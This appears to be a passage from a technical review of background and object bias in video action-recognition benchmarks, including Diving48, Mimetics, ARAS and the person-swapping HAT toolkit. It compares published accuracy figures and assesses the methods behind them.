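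Every Diving48 clip shows a board, a pool and spectators. Many divers take part in each competition, they look much alike, and no object is specific to one type of dive. A single frame can show whether the diver is curled up or folded at the hips with straight legs, which rules out many labels, but it can't show the number of somersaults. The visible body position may partly explain why static features got 9% and not 2%.

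To build Diving48, Li and colleagues downloaded videos of major competitions and cut them into pieces of about a minute. Crowd workers transcribed the information board shown before each dive, which supplied the label, and marked the dive's start and end. This gave 18,404 clips, 16,067 for training and 2,337 for testing.

The researchers then tried two existing kinds of network. The Temporal Segment Network (TSN), which combines predictions from a few frames spread across the clip, scored 16.8% from colour frames alone, although the same kind of model gets 85.1% on UCF-101 from three frames. It scored 19.6% from optical flow alone and 20.3% from the two together. C3D, whose filters span several frames, did better with longer stretches of video, scoring 11.5% with 8 frames, 16.4% with 16, 21.0% with 32 and 27.6% with 64. Li and colleagues concluded that the longer-range order of movements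 matters on Diving48 and that existing networks were poor at using it.

### Wrong labels and later scores

Errors in the labels caused a large part of Diving48's low scores. Zhang, Gupta and Zisserman (2021) call the first version's labels noisy in *Temporal Query Networks for Fine-grained Video Understanding*. A corrected version came out in October 2020, and the widely used video toolkit MMAction2 provides only the corrected labels in its instructions, *Preparing Diving48*. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested TSN with colour and flow on the corrected labels, it scored 52.5%, against 20.3% on the original ones.

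The bias figures date from 2018, so they have the same problem. Wrong labels also lower the accuracy of static classifiers, which makes a dataset look less biased than it is. If, for illustration, a third of the test labels were wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 14% would have scored about the 9% in the table. The true object bias would then be 1.9 instead of 1.5, still well below HMDB51 and UCF-101. Errors in the training labels would have lowered the score further.

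Training on longer stretches of video still helped after the correction. Zhang and colleagues' network scored 58.8% when trained on 8 frames at a time and 80.4% when trained on whole clips. *Extending Video Masked Autoencoders to 128 frames* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a network that first learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled video. It scored 75.7% when both stages of training used 32 frames and 87.9% when both used 128. The average clip is about 160 frames long.

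Diving48 still contains some clues in the background. Li and colleagues put clips from each competition in both training and testing, to avoid a bias towards particular competitions. Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021), in *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, object that this increases the risk of bias, because the test never includes an unfamiliar pool. Their objection is sound, and Soomro and colleagues recommended keeping related UCF-101 clips together for the same reason. Replays could add to the problem, because competition videos show the same dive again from other angles, and Li and colleagues don't describe keeping a dive and its replays on the same side of the split.

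To see whether networks use the background, Broomé and colleagues trained them on ordinary Diving48 clips and tested them on altered ones. In one version they blurred everything except the diver, and in another they covered the diver with a plain box and left the background unchanged. They compared a 3D convolutional network, which treats time as a third dimension of the image, with a recurrent network, which processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Both networks had scored 50.1% on ordinary clips.

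With the diver hidden, the convolutional network scored about 10% (19% of its original accuracy) and the recurrent one about 7% (14%), against 2% by chance. With only the diver sharp, both scored about 12%. Broomé and colleagues take this as evidence of spatial bias, and it probably is. But the covering box moves with the diver and must change shape as the diver curls up or stretches out, so some of the remaining accuracy could come from the box. Both altered versions also look unlike anything in the training data, which would explain why accuracy was so low even with the diver sharp.

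Scores have since risen above 90%. The highest is 94.9%, from *Extending Video Masked Autoencoders to 128 frames*, which used a larger network that had also learned from unlabelled Kinetics clips. *FineX* (Ul Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.9% by combining video with estimates of the diver's pose. *DiA* (Singh and Chhipa, 2026) reached 92.8% from video alone by adding a small trainable part to a frozen CLIP. Both papers claim the state of the art, *DiA* only among models that use video alone, but neither compares its result with the 94.9%.

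Ul Hassan and colleagues trained a network on only the positions of the diver's joints, without images, and it scored 85.9% on Diving48. Body movement is therefore enough to identify most of the dives, as the benchmark's designers intended.

The other result concerns DINOv2, a network trained only on still images. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares it with a network of the same name as the paper, which was trained on video. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small classifier on top of each. On Diving48, DINOv2 scored 82.5% and V-JEPA 2 scored 90.1% at the same resolution. The gap was much wider on Something-Something, where DINOv2 scored 50.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%. The classifier received the features of every frame and could compare them, so this was not a single-frame test. But DINOv2's score means that a high score on Diving48 is weak evidence that the underlying network learned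 about movement from video.

### Measuring bias with written descriptions

Diving48 avoids static cues by covering only one sport. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, argue that such datasets suit specialised models better than general ones. They instead kept the ordinary datasets and looked for clips whose labels can be predicted from objects alone.

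Their method uses LLaVA-1.6, a model that can describe pictures, to write a description of eight evenly spaced frames from each video. A language model then reduces each description to a list of objects, to the activities, or to the verbs alone. A third model turns the resulting text into a vector, with similar meanings giving similar vectors. An object list leaves out the rest of the picture, whereas painting a person out of a video can leave visible traces.

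The researchers tested each kind of text in two ways. In the zero-shot test, they chose the action label whose vector was closest to the text's, so a list that includes a piano leads to "playing piano" by common sense. In the trained test, they used a linear classifier that learned from the training clips and could also pick up links particular to the collection, such as flower bouquets in videos of people applying makeup. Shvetsova and colleagues follow RESOUND's definitions but measure bias by plain accuracy, without the logarithm.

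They applied this to twelve collections. Six are for action classification, and in the other six the task is to find the video that matches a sentence. Diving48 is not among them. These are the results for the classification collections, with the share of test clips that the researchers later removed:

| Collection | Object lists, zero-shot | Object lists, trained | Verbs, trained | Test clips removed |
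|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73.5% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 42.2% | 55% |
| Kinetics-600 | 41.8% | 60.4% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Kinetics-700 | 37.0% | 52.3% | 34.9% | 48% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 24% |
| Something-Something | 5.3% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 7% |

The Kinetics-400 result of 60.7% is far above the 23% that follows from the RESOUND figure. In the RESOUND formula, it corresponds to an object bias of 5.5 instead of 4.5. For UCF-101, the two methods nearly agree, at 80% and 76%. RESOUND therefore seems to have badly underestimated how much objects give away the label in Kinetics, probably because many Kinetics labels name specific things and a 2018 image network could identify only some of them.

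The descriptions contain errors but are accurate enough for this purpose. People who checked 761 listed objects from UCF-101 frames confirmed 87.6% of them, and the researchers estimated the rate of invented objects at about 6%. A more serious problem is that the descriptions can omit the details that distinguish a dataset's actions. On Something-Something, even the full descriptions scored only 6.4% in the zero-shot test, because the caption of a still image rarely reveals whether a cup is moving left or right. The low object score there is partly a limit of the method, although results from networks that process the video also show that objects are weak predictors of the label on this dataset.

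To measure single-frame bias, Shvetsova and colleagues compared the description of one frame with the descriptions of all eight. In zero-shot tests, the middle frame gave 39.7% on Kinetics-400 and 61.3% on UCF-101, while all eight gave 48.0% and 66.3%. The best-scoring frame matched all eight on Kinetics-400 and came within 3.5 points on every other dataset except ActivityNet, whose videos are long. One well-chosen frame therefore provides most of what the descriptions contribute. Frame order could still be useful on these datasets, since a model that compares texts may be bad at using the order of eight captions.

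Object lists also worked well for finding videos from a sentence, though less consistently. On DiDeMo, using them found the right video 27.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the full descriptions. On Spoken Moments in Time, the figures were 29.8% and 45.9%.

The last step was to remove test clips whose labels could be predicted from objects alone. For each classification dataset, the researchers built nine classifiers that used only lists of objects, varying the wording of the labels and the sample of training clips. They removed a test clip if all nine classified it correctly. This removed nearly three quarters of the UCF-101 test set but only 7% of the Something-Something test set.

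They then tested 24 video networks on the original and reduced test sets of three datasets. Most networks lost between 13 and 25 points on Kinetics-400, and between 2 and 3.5 points on Something-Something. On UCF-101, the losses ranged from about one point to more than 20, and the ranking of some networks changed.

Shvetsova and colleagues interpret these losses as reliance on objects, but other things contribute. Clips with obvious objects are probably also clear and typical, so a network that ignored objects might find them easy too. Removing them also changes the mix of labels, because some labels lose most of their clips. The researchers' second reduced set removes the same number of clips but keeps the original label proportions, and on Kinetics-400 the losses with this set were roughly 30% smaller. The remaining clips are also a milder test than clips with misleading cues, because their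 objects don't reveal the label but don't necessarily suggest a wrong one either.

Comparing the networks is more informative than the size of their losses, since they were all tested on the same clips. Larger networks and, to some extent, those with more training data lost less performance in classification, but larger networks lost more when searching for videos that match a sentence. Shvetsova and colleagues suggest that a larger text component may have learned more object names, which would encourage the video component to focus on objects as well.

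## Mimetics and rare-scene tests: real videos of actions outside their usual setting

A real video is a harder test than Shvetsova and colleagues' reduced test sets when the action's usual props or place are missing or replaced by those of a different action. For example, people mime playing the violin, and some skate on lakes instead of rinks. Two groups of researchers collected such videos from YouTube to test recognisers trained on Kinetics.

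### Greying out the people in Kinetics

Before collecting any videos of mimes, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, measured how much of Kinetics a network can label without seeing the people. They ran a person detector on every clip, linked the boxes from frame to frame, and filled them with grey. In another version, they kept the boxes and greyed out everything else. They trained a 3D convolutional network on the original clips and on each masked version, and tested each network on all three.

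| Training clips | Tested on original clips | Tested with people greyed out | Tested with all but the people greyed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People greyed out | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| All but the people greyed out | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

The network trained on original clips still named more than a third of the actions after the people were removed, which measures its reliance on background. The accuracy of the network trained without people measures representation bias. It scored 65.7% on ordinary clips, only 8.8 points below the normally trained network, and did better on some classes, such as playing basketball (74% against 66%) and riding an elephant (94% against 86%). But each class has about 50 test clips, so a gain of eight points is four clips. The paper lists the ten largest gains among 400 classes, and some of them are probably luck.

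Weinzaepfel and Rogez describe this network as never having seen a human in training, which is a little too strong. Their detector found nobody in 15.3% of Kinetics clips, mainly close-ups of faces and videos filmed from the person's own viewpoint, where the face or hands presumably stayed visible. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with the opposite version. A box around a skier also contains snow, so the 65.3% in the last row does not measure body movement alone.

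### 713 mimes

To collect videos of mimed actions, Weinzaepfel and Rogez chose 50 Kinetics classes, most of which involve an object, such as playing the accordion, brushing teeth or juggling a soccer ball. They searched YouTube in several languages for the name of each action with words such as "miming" or "imitating", and for the name of an object with "imaginary" or "invisible". These searches didn't find enough clips, so they also watched hours of video looking for more, and dropped the classes that still had too few. Mimetics has 713 clips of 1 to 10 seconds, or about 14 per class. That is too few to train on, so researchers use it only for testing.

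Mime artists perform in 203 of the clips, and the others show people playing mime games or joking on social media. In one clip, soccer players celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl, and a standard network labelled it "shooting goal (soccer)".

The researchers also noted whether an object or the scene in each clip still gives a clue to the action. Of the clips, 644 lack a relevant object, 644 lack a relevant scene, and 584 lack both. The other 129 have at least one of these clues, such as the surfboard in a clip of someone practising indoors.

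Mimes are arguably a fair test because people can recognise an action without its props, so the movement must contain enough information. Weinzaepfel and Rogez argue that a system meant to match people should recognise mimes too, without training on them. They made sure that a human observer could recognise the actions but published no human score. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured human accuracy in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, using computer-animated figures that copied the recorded movements of two actors. People described the mimed action correctly in their own words 89.5% of the time, and picked it from four options 99.6% of the time. The researchers had kept only recordings for which at least two of three authors gave the same label, so these scores apply to clear mimes.

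### Colour, motion and pose

Weinzaepfel and Rogez compared a network that used colour frames, another that used optical flow, and several that used pose. The pose networks started from a detector that estimates where a person's joints are. Some used the joint positions directly. Another, SIP-Net, used the 2,048 numbers that the detector computes for each person just before it estimates the joints, and added a single trainable layer that processes 32 frames at a time. All the networks trained on the 400 Kinetics classes and had to choose among all 400 on Mimetics.

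The colour network scored 74.5% on Kinetics but 8.6% on Mimetics. The flow network scored 11.8%, and averaging in the colour network's answers lowered this to 10.5%. SIP-Net scored highest, at 14.2%, although it scored only 32.8% on Kinetics. The networks that used joint positions scored between 5.8% and 12.6%. Pretraining a colour network on 65 million social-media videos helped only a little, giving 11.3%. Later models have not done better on the full list of labels. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues got between 4.6% and 6.3% from a standard classifier and two contrastive image-text models. In the same study, a video language model reached 66.6%, but it had only five labels to choose from.

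Results differ greatly between groups of clips, which the average does not show. The table counts every clip equally, which changes the totals slightly. The row for clips with a remaining clue follows from the published figures for all clips and for clips with no clue.

| Mimetics clips | Number | Colour | Flow | SIP-Net (pose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 713 | 8.4% | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| No clue from object or scene | 584 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
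| Some clue from object or scene | 129 | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Actions with a large object | 445 | 6.7% | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| Actions with a small object or none | 268 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| Performed by a mime artist | 203 | 4.9% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Performed by someone else | 510 | 9.8% | 13.5% | 17.8% |

The colour network was nearly six times as accurate on clips where an object or the scene still gave a clue. SIP-Net also did better on those clips, which suggests that they are easier in other ways too, but its accuracy less than doubled.

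Object size clearly affected how well the networks recognised mimes. In ordinary videos of archery or guitar playing, the object is large, and maps of the image regions that most influenced the colour network show that it relied mainly on the area around the object. It recognised none of the 19 archery mimes, while SIP-Net recognised 7. A toothbrush is small and mostly hidden by the hand, so the colour network had learned to use the face and hands. It recognised 6 of the 15 toothbrushing mimes, while SIP-Net recognised 1.

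Optical flow does not contain colour or texture, which sometimes helps recognition. In one video, a person mimed playing the piano on a table covered with a cloth. The colour network predicted "massage back", presumably because the table looked like a massage table. The flow network predicted "playing piano", and Weinzaepfel and Rogez suggest that a piano and a covered table look much the same in optical flow.

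### What pose loses

SIP-Net got about 42 more of the 713 clips right than the colour network, too many to be chance. It got only 20 more right than flow, which could be chance. Relying on pose greatly lowers accuracy on ordinary video, where SIP-Net got less than half as many clips right as the colour network.

There are three main reasons for this. The detector finds no person in some clips. It also records one point for the whole head and none for the fingers, so SIP-Net scored zero on sniffing and drumming fingers. Many Kinetics labels also depend on the object, such as the different classes for eating different foods, and a pose network lacks the information to tell them apart. Estimating joint positions adds further errors, and SIP-Net probably beat the joint-position networks on most web video because it skips this step. However, SIP-Net's input may still contain traces of clothing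 or a held object, because the detector computes it from the picture of the person.

Pose works best on actions with large, regular movements. SIP-Net scored 88.9% on deadlifting in Kinetics and 63.6% on mimed deadlifting.

*Skeleton-Mimetics* tests this approach on clips chosen to suit it. In *Quo Vadis, Skeleton Action Recognition?*, Gupta, Thatipelli and colleagues (2020) kept 319 sequences from 23 classes, all with exaggerated movements and no real object, and converted them into 3D skeletons. They trained on skeletons from 152 ordinary Kinetics classes, leaving out classes that skeletons can't distinguish, such as peeling apples or walking through snow. The best network scored 57.4% on the mimes, but it only had to choose among the 23 classes, where guessing gets about 4%, so its score is not comparable with SIP-Net's 14.2%. Accuracy was 93% for golf driving but 17% for playing the guitar.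 Training only on the 23 test classes reduced the network's score to 49.2%, so training on unrelated actions helped.

### How mimes differ from real actions

The fall from 74.5% to 8.6% reflects more than reliance on background, because a mime changes the movement as well as the setting. Weinzaepfel and Rogez note that mimes exaggerate, partly for comedy and partly to suggest the missing object. An artist pretending to read a newspaper moves the head far more than a reader does. This exaggeration lowered every network's accuracy. On the clips with mime artists, SIP-Net lost its advantage, with 11 correct answers against 10 for colour and 13 for flow.

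A pose network in *Pose and Joint-Aware Action Recognition* (Shah, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its only input is a set of maps showing where each joint was during the clip, so it can't rely on objects or scenery. After training on ordinary clips of the 50 Mimetics classes, it scored 44.4% on other ordinary clips and 26.6% on the mimes. Missing props can't directly explain this 18-point drop. Either the movements differ, or the software that finds the joints works less well on these videos. A colour network probably suffers from the same differences, as well as losing its usual cues.

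Shah and colleagues report their 26.6% as an improvement on SIP-Net, which scored 25.1% with the same 50 training classes. The difference is about 11 clips, which is weak evidence that either network is better. Comparisons within a class are even less reliable, since no class has more than 27 clips and tying a tie has eight.

The list of labels also makes the test harder. SIP-Net's accuracy rose from 14.2% to 25.1% when it trained on 50 classes instead of 400, so many of its errors with 400 classes were confusions with labels that never occur in Mimetics. Miming eating cake looks like miming eating any other food, and none of the six networks for which Weinzaepfel and Rogez list results by class recognised any clip of eating cake. However, merging similar labels raised the scores only slightly.

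It is also debatable whether "playing violin" is always the right answer for a person without a violin. Weinzaepfel and Rogez say that an ideal system would name the action and also report that it is mimed, but Mimetics scores only the name. Scoring only the name makes sense for software that searches for funny videos, but a system that logs what people do in a workshop should not record an imaginary drill as a real one.

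Animation allows a cleaner comparison because the movement can stay the same while the background changes. Cho and colleagues placed their animated mimes in front of a blank background, a matching photograph (such as a basketball court for a basketball shot) or a misleading one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the six models they tested, described 19.8% of the actions correctly on the blank background, 51.2% on the matching one and 12.8% on the misleading one. People scored about 90% on all three. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

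### Rare scenes and objects in ordinary actions

The other approach uses real actions and changes only the setting. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built two such tests in *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*.

The researchers made one rare-scene test by dividing Kinetics differently. A network trained to recognise places gave every clip a scene label, and the researchers counted how often each scene occurred for each action. Of 989 abseiling clips, for example, 164 had the label "rope bridge". For each action, they put at least 50 clips with the rarest scenes in the test set and drew 400 training clips from the rest, so that no scene appeared in both sets for the same action. This gave 80,000 training clips and 10,236 test clips in 200 classes. They made similar splits by object, using a network trained to recognise objects, and by scene and object together.

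For the other test, called ARAS (Action with Rare Scenes), they browsed Kinetics, thought of places where each action seldom happens, and searched YouTube for combinations such as ice skating on a clear lake and eating watermelon on a farm. They checked the videos by hand, removed any that were in the Kinetics training set, and kept about ten clips per class. This worked for only 104 of the 400 classes. Labels such as "biking through snow" already include the scene, and actions such as jumping into a pool can't happen anywhere else. ARAS has 1,038 clips, of which 640 belong to 64 classes that are also in the new Kinetics split.

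Duan and colleagues trained two networks on the new training set: TSN and SlowOnly, a 3D convolutional network.

| Test clips | TSN | SlowOnly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kinetics clips, 200 classes | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| Kinetics clips with rare scenes, 200 classes | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| ARAS, 64 classes | 55.8% | 51.0% |

Both networks lost between 20 and 24 points, a large drop but much smaller than the one on mimes. This may be because the object is usually still there, such as the watermelon in a video of someone eating watermelon on a farm.

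Some of the drop may have other causes. The place network can give a clip a rare scene label because it misclassified a dark or cluttered picture, and such a clip may be hard for any recogniser. ARAS avoids this problem because people chose the clips, but its 64 classes may be harder or easier than the 200 used for the ordinary score. The best evidence that scenes matter is that accuracy fell steadily as Duan and colleagues reduced the overlap between training and test scenes.

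ARAS is also small, with 640 clips. Duan and colleagues trained TSN ten times with different random starting points and found that its score typically varied by 0.3 points, so they treat differences above 0.8 points as significant. This accounts for the randomness of training but not the choice of clips. At an accuracy near 55%, a different selection of 640 similar clips would typically change the score by about two points. Comparing two networks on the same clips is more reliable, but a one-point lead still means only about six clips. Real clips of this kind are hard to find, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) made synthetic ones in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*. Researchers still use ARAS, including Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) in *ALBAR*.

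### Two remedies: adversarial training and web data

Duan and colleagues' first remedy, SMAD, trains a network to recognise actions while making its features useless for recognising scenes and objects. They attached extra classifiers to the network that try to guess the scene, the object and other properties of the clip from its features. The extra classifiers learn to guess as well as they can. The main network learns to minimise

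L_action − λ₁L₁ − λ₂L₂ − …

where L_action is its error on the action, L₁, L₂ and so on are the errors of the extra classifiers, and each λ sets how much that classifier counts. The minus signs reward the network when the extra classifiers fail. The correct scenes and objects come mostly from other networks, so nobody has to label them by hand.

This kind of training is unstable when the λ values are large. Duan and colleagues suspected that the network was pooling information evenly from the whole picture, including parts with only background, so they added a small module that learns which parts to weight. On ARAS, the extra classifiers alone raised SlowOnly from 51.0% to 55.8%, the module alone to 51.6%, and the two together to 58.4%.

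The other remedy, OmniDebias, adds images from Google and videos from Instagram to the training data. It first uses a trained network to discard those that don't seem to show the action. It then sorts the rest by how common the scene is for that action and keeps only the one-third with the rarest scenes.

| SlowOnly trained with | ARAS, 64 classes | Kinetics clips with rare scenes | Ordinary Kinetics clips |
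|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics only | 51.0% | 51.9% | 75.1% |
| SMAD | 58.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% |
| OmniDebias | 69.2% | 60.7% | 78.7% |
| Both | 71.6% | 62.7% | 78.4% |

Web data helped far more than SMAD and also improved accuracy on ordinary clips. Some of this gain comes from having more data. The clearest evidence for selecting rare scenes comes from TSN, which scored 55.8% on ARAS without web data. Its score rose to 68.3% with the third of the Google images that had the rarest scenes, compared with 64.1% with a random third and 65.5% with all of them. Selecting images by scene added about four points over selecting them at random.

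With both remedies, the gap between ordinary clips and ARAS shrank from 24 points to 7, but the gap between ordinary clips and rare-scene Kinetics clips shrank only from 23 to 16. This may be because the researchers thought up the ARAS combinations and searched for examples, so they may be the kind of unusual scene that also turns up in web images, while the rare scenes in Kinetics are whatever was left over.

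The ordinary network scored 51.7% on the split that combined rare scenes and rare objects. Penalising scene information raised this to 53.2%, penalising object information to 52.9%, and penalising both to 53.5%. Because the test mixes the two kinds of clip, these scores don't show which kind of rarity lowered the score more.

The researchers also retrained the networks on Diving48, where the scene helps little. With the corrected labels, SlowOnly scored 53.9% after ordinary Kinetics training, 55.7% after SMAD, and 59.7% after SMAD and the rare-scene Instagram videos together. The 1.8-point gain from SMAD is the better evidence that discouraging scene and object cues leads a network to learn more about the body, because SMAD adds no training clips.

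## The Human-centric Analysis Toolkit: a person from one video in the setting of another

Mimetics and ARAS together contain fewer than 1,800 clips because people had to find each one. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, make mismatched clips with software instead. Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) cuts the people out of test videos that already have action labels and pastes them into other videos. Processing the whole Kinetics-400 validation set took 20 hours on 20 graphics cards.

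Testing recognisers on videos with the people removed is an older idea than HAT. *cvpaper.challenge in 2016* (2017) describes an experiment on UCF-101 that blacked out the middle of the frame. Accuracy was 47.42% without the human and 56.91% with the human. Blacking out the middle is a cruder way to remove a person than HAT's method, which follows the person's outline.

### Cutting out the person and filling the hole

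A segmentation program first marked the pixels that belong to a person in each frame. Chung and colleagues used SeMask, which was built for still images, because it gave better results than programs built for video. An inpainting program then replaced the person with a plausible continuation of the surroundings to make a background-only clip. For the human-only clip, they kept the person and painted everything else in the average colour of the dataset. They avoided the average colour of the frame because green would suggest a sports field and blue would suggest water.

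To make a swapped clip, the toolkit pastes a person onto a background-only clip from another video. There are four versions:

- **Random:** the background comes from any other action class.
- **Close:** it comes from one of the five classes with the most similar settings.
- **Far:** it comes from one of the 200 classes with the least similar settings.
- **Same:** it comes from another video of the same action.

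To decide which settings are similar, Chung and colleagues ran a place-recognition network on every frame and averaged its predictions for each class. The distance between two classes is the sum of the differences between their averages.

The Human-centric Analysis Toolkit's swap tests use only clips in which the person fills 5% to 50% of every frame, which leaves 5,631 of the 19,877 validation clips. The tests therefore exclude most clips with extreme close-ups or distant figures. Each remaining clip gets three different backgrounds.

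The removal step works well but not perfectly. Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*, used the toolkit's method on Kinetics and checked 600 of the results by eye. The people were completely gone in 96.3% of these, and any who remained were tiny or part of a crowd. But the filled area was sometimes blurry where a person had touched an object, and sometimes an outline of the body remained, which might give a recogniser a little information about posture. Chung and colleagues' code page lists a different inpainting program from the one in their paper, so later scores may come from clips that were filled in differently.

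### The four measures

Two of the measures compare accuracy on edited clips with accuracy on the originals:

Background-Only Ratio = accuracy on background-only clips / accuracy on original clips

Human-Only Ratio = accuracy on human-only clips / accuracy on original clips

The other two metrics use the swapped clips. Swap Human Accuracy is the share of clips for which the model predicts the person's action, and Swap Background Error is the share for which it predicts the action in the video the background came from. Any other prediction counts towards neither, so the two needn't add up to 100%.

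Papers don't all define the last measure in the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues describe it as a share of wrong answers rather than of all answers. That would turn a score of 29.5% into about 35% for a model that named the person's action 16.8% of the time.

### What 74 models scored in 2022

Chung and colleagues tested 74 models trained on Kinetics from the MMAction2 toolkit. The models covered 14 designs, mostly convolutional networks, and none is newer than 2021. With the people removed from the videos, the models kept about 70% of their original accuracy, and with only the people left, they kept about 30%. On the random swaps, they predicted the person's action 16.8% of the time on average and the background's action 29.5% of the time. More than half of the predictions matched neither.

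These are six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original clips | Person removed | Same-class swap | Random swap: person's action | Random swap: background's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 71.8 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| TIN | 70.9 | 48.3 | 58.6 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| TSM | 74.1 | 52.3 | 66.6 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| TimeSformer | 78.0 | 53.9 | 65.3 | 15.6 | 28.8 |
| SlowFast | 78.1 | 56.1 | 69.6 | 18.2 | 33.6 |
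| CSN, pretrained on social-media videos | 82.4 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 25.2 | 32.2 |

The Background-Only Ratio is between 0.68 and 0.72 for all six models, so it hardly distinguishes them. Swap Background Error distinguishes them better. TIN and TSM have similar ratios, but TSM chose the background's action 13 percentage points more often.

SlowFast also did worse when the settings matched less well. It named the person's action in 29.2% of the close swaps and 15.4% of the far ones, and its background error rose from 29.4% to 40.0%. The far group probably contains more classes with unmistakable settings, because a class like ice skating is far from nearly every other class.

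Models trained on fewer frames depended slightly more on the background. The Background-Only Ratio of TSN was 0.679 with 8 frames, 0.683 with 5 and 0.694 with 3. How the frames were chosen mattered a little more. For TSM, the ratio was 0.675 when frames were spread over the whole video and 0.703 when they came from one short stretch. Chung and colleagues suggest that a network with few frames, or frames from a short stretch, can't learn much about movement.

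That is plausible, but the effects are small. The accuracy gap between TSN with 3 frames and with 8 is about one point. The researchers used published models without retraining them and say they can't guarantee that the other settings were comparable.

Pretraining on more data had a mixed effect. One version of CSN rose from 75.5% to 81.5% accuracy on ordinary clips after pretraining on 65 million social-media videos. On swapped clips, it predicted the person's action more often (22.1% instead of 17.9%), but also the background's action (32.7% instead of 31.6%). The pretraining probably made it better at recognising everything in the picture.

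Chung and colleagues also checked the swap scores against two other tests. Swap Human Accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on Mimetics, so models rank in much the same order on the artificial clips as on videos of real mimes. It correlated less with the "pointing game", which checks whether the image region that most influenced a network lies on the person. The pointing game mostly measures the person's size. Its correlation with size was 0.90, against 0.41 for Swap Human Accuracy.

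### How much of the loss comes from pasting

A pasted person has cut edges, the wrong lighting and often the wrong scale, and any of these could cause errors even in a model that ignores the setting. Same-class swaps have these defects too, but the setting fits the action. *Noise or Signal* (2020) uses the same comparison for object recognition in still images, where accuracy is 6 to 22 points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the right class.

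For the 28 models that Chung and colleagues list in detail, accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower on same-class swaps than on original clips, and another 40 to 52 points lower on random swaps. This suggests that the mismatched setting causes most of the loss and pasting causes a small part. The 7 to 13 point drop is approximate, because the original accuracy covers all 19,877 clips and the swaps cover only the 5,631 with a suitably sized person.

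Using same-class swaps as a control has a bigger problem. The background still reveals the label, so a model could ignore a badly pasted person and lose little accuracy. SlowFast scored 56.1% with nobody in the picture, 69.6% with a pasted person in a fitting setting and 78.1% on the originals, so the pasted person added about 13 points and the real one 22. Across the 28 models, the pasted person added roughly 40% to 70% as much as the real one. The loss of the person's own props may explain part of the gap, and the difference in clips applies here too. Still, pasting seems to damage the evidence from the person quite a lot, so the 16.8% understates how well these models could recognise an undamaged person in the wrong place.

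*DEVIAS* (Bae, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) provides a check on real clips, without pasting. It used a dataset labelled for both action and scene, and separated the test clips by whether the same pairing of action and scene occurred in training. For example, walking a dog on grass was a familiar pairing, while walking one in a snowfield was unfamiliar. An ordinary video transformer scored 82.5% on familiar pairings and 34.9% on unfamiliar ones. Some of that gap may arise because the two groups contain different actions, but it is about as large as the gap between same-class and random swaps.

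The background from the other video also misleads the recogniser by suggesting a different action. Bae and colleagues tested a similar transformer on SCUBA, in which Li, Liu and colleagues put people in front of still images instead of other action videos. The transformer scored between 41.6% and 49.6%, compared with 76.8% on ordinary Kinetics clips. The models and clips differ from those in HAT, but accuracy falls less when the new background doesn't belong to another action.

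### Coffee mugs count as background

The toolkit treats everything except the person as background, including objects in the person's hands. Chung and colleagues give the example of "drinking coffee", where the mug counts as background. They considered keeping a box around the person instead, but a box would also keep some of the setting.

This affects all four measures. If a model labels a background-only clip "drinking coffee" because the mug is still there, it has used an object that the label names. A mug isn't a spurious cue for drinking coffee, although Chung and colleagues call such results "right for the wrong reason". The human-only clip has the opposite problem, because it shows someone raising an empty hand, which is closer to mime than to the labelled action.

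Swapped clips can have both problems. The coffee drinker appears without the mug, in a scene that may still contain the other person's pineapple and knife, so "cutting pineapple" is a wrong but understandable answer. The 29.5% combines reliance on places with reliance on objects, and HAT can't separate the two. The share from objects could be large, since Shvetsova and colleagues got 60.7% on Kinetics-400 from lists of objects alone.

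The method of removing people also matters. Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered people with grey boxes, and their network kept 52% of its accuracy on Kinetics instead of 70%. Their boxes also hid many held objects, and a grey box looks less natural than a filled hole. Either difference could explain the lower figure.

### How people do on edited clips

It is hard to say whether 70% is too high without a human score. Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, showed 28 people one clip from each of 50 actions, with five answers to choose from. They took more care than Chung and colleagues to hide traces of the body. They combined the person's outlines from all the frames, enlarged the result and filled that same area throughout the clip, so the hole didn't move.

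| | Original clips | Background only | Body only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% | 94% |
| Network trained on ordinary frames | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| Network with separate body and background streams | 66% | 43% | 63% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Human viewers kept more than three quarters of their accuracy when the person was removed from the clip, so a high Background-Only Ratio isn't a fault in itself. The setting contains a lot of information about the action. Human viewers differed from the ordinary network on the body-only clips, where they still got nearly everything right and the network did no better than chance.

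The network's failure doesn't mean that the body-only clips are useless to networks. The third row shows a network that had body-only pictures in training, and it got 63% on them. This supports the warning by Kobayashi and colleagues about people-only clips, since the Human-Only Ratio measures partly how a model copes with strange pictures. (People cope with them easily, which is also a relevant difference.)

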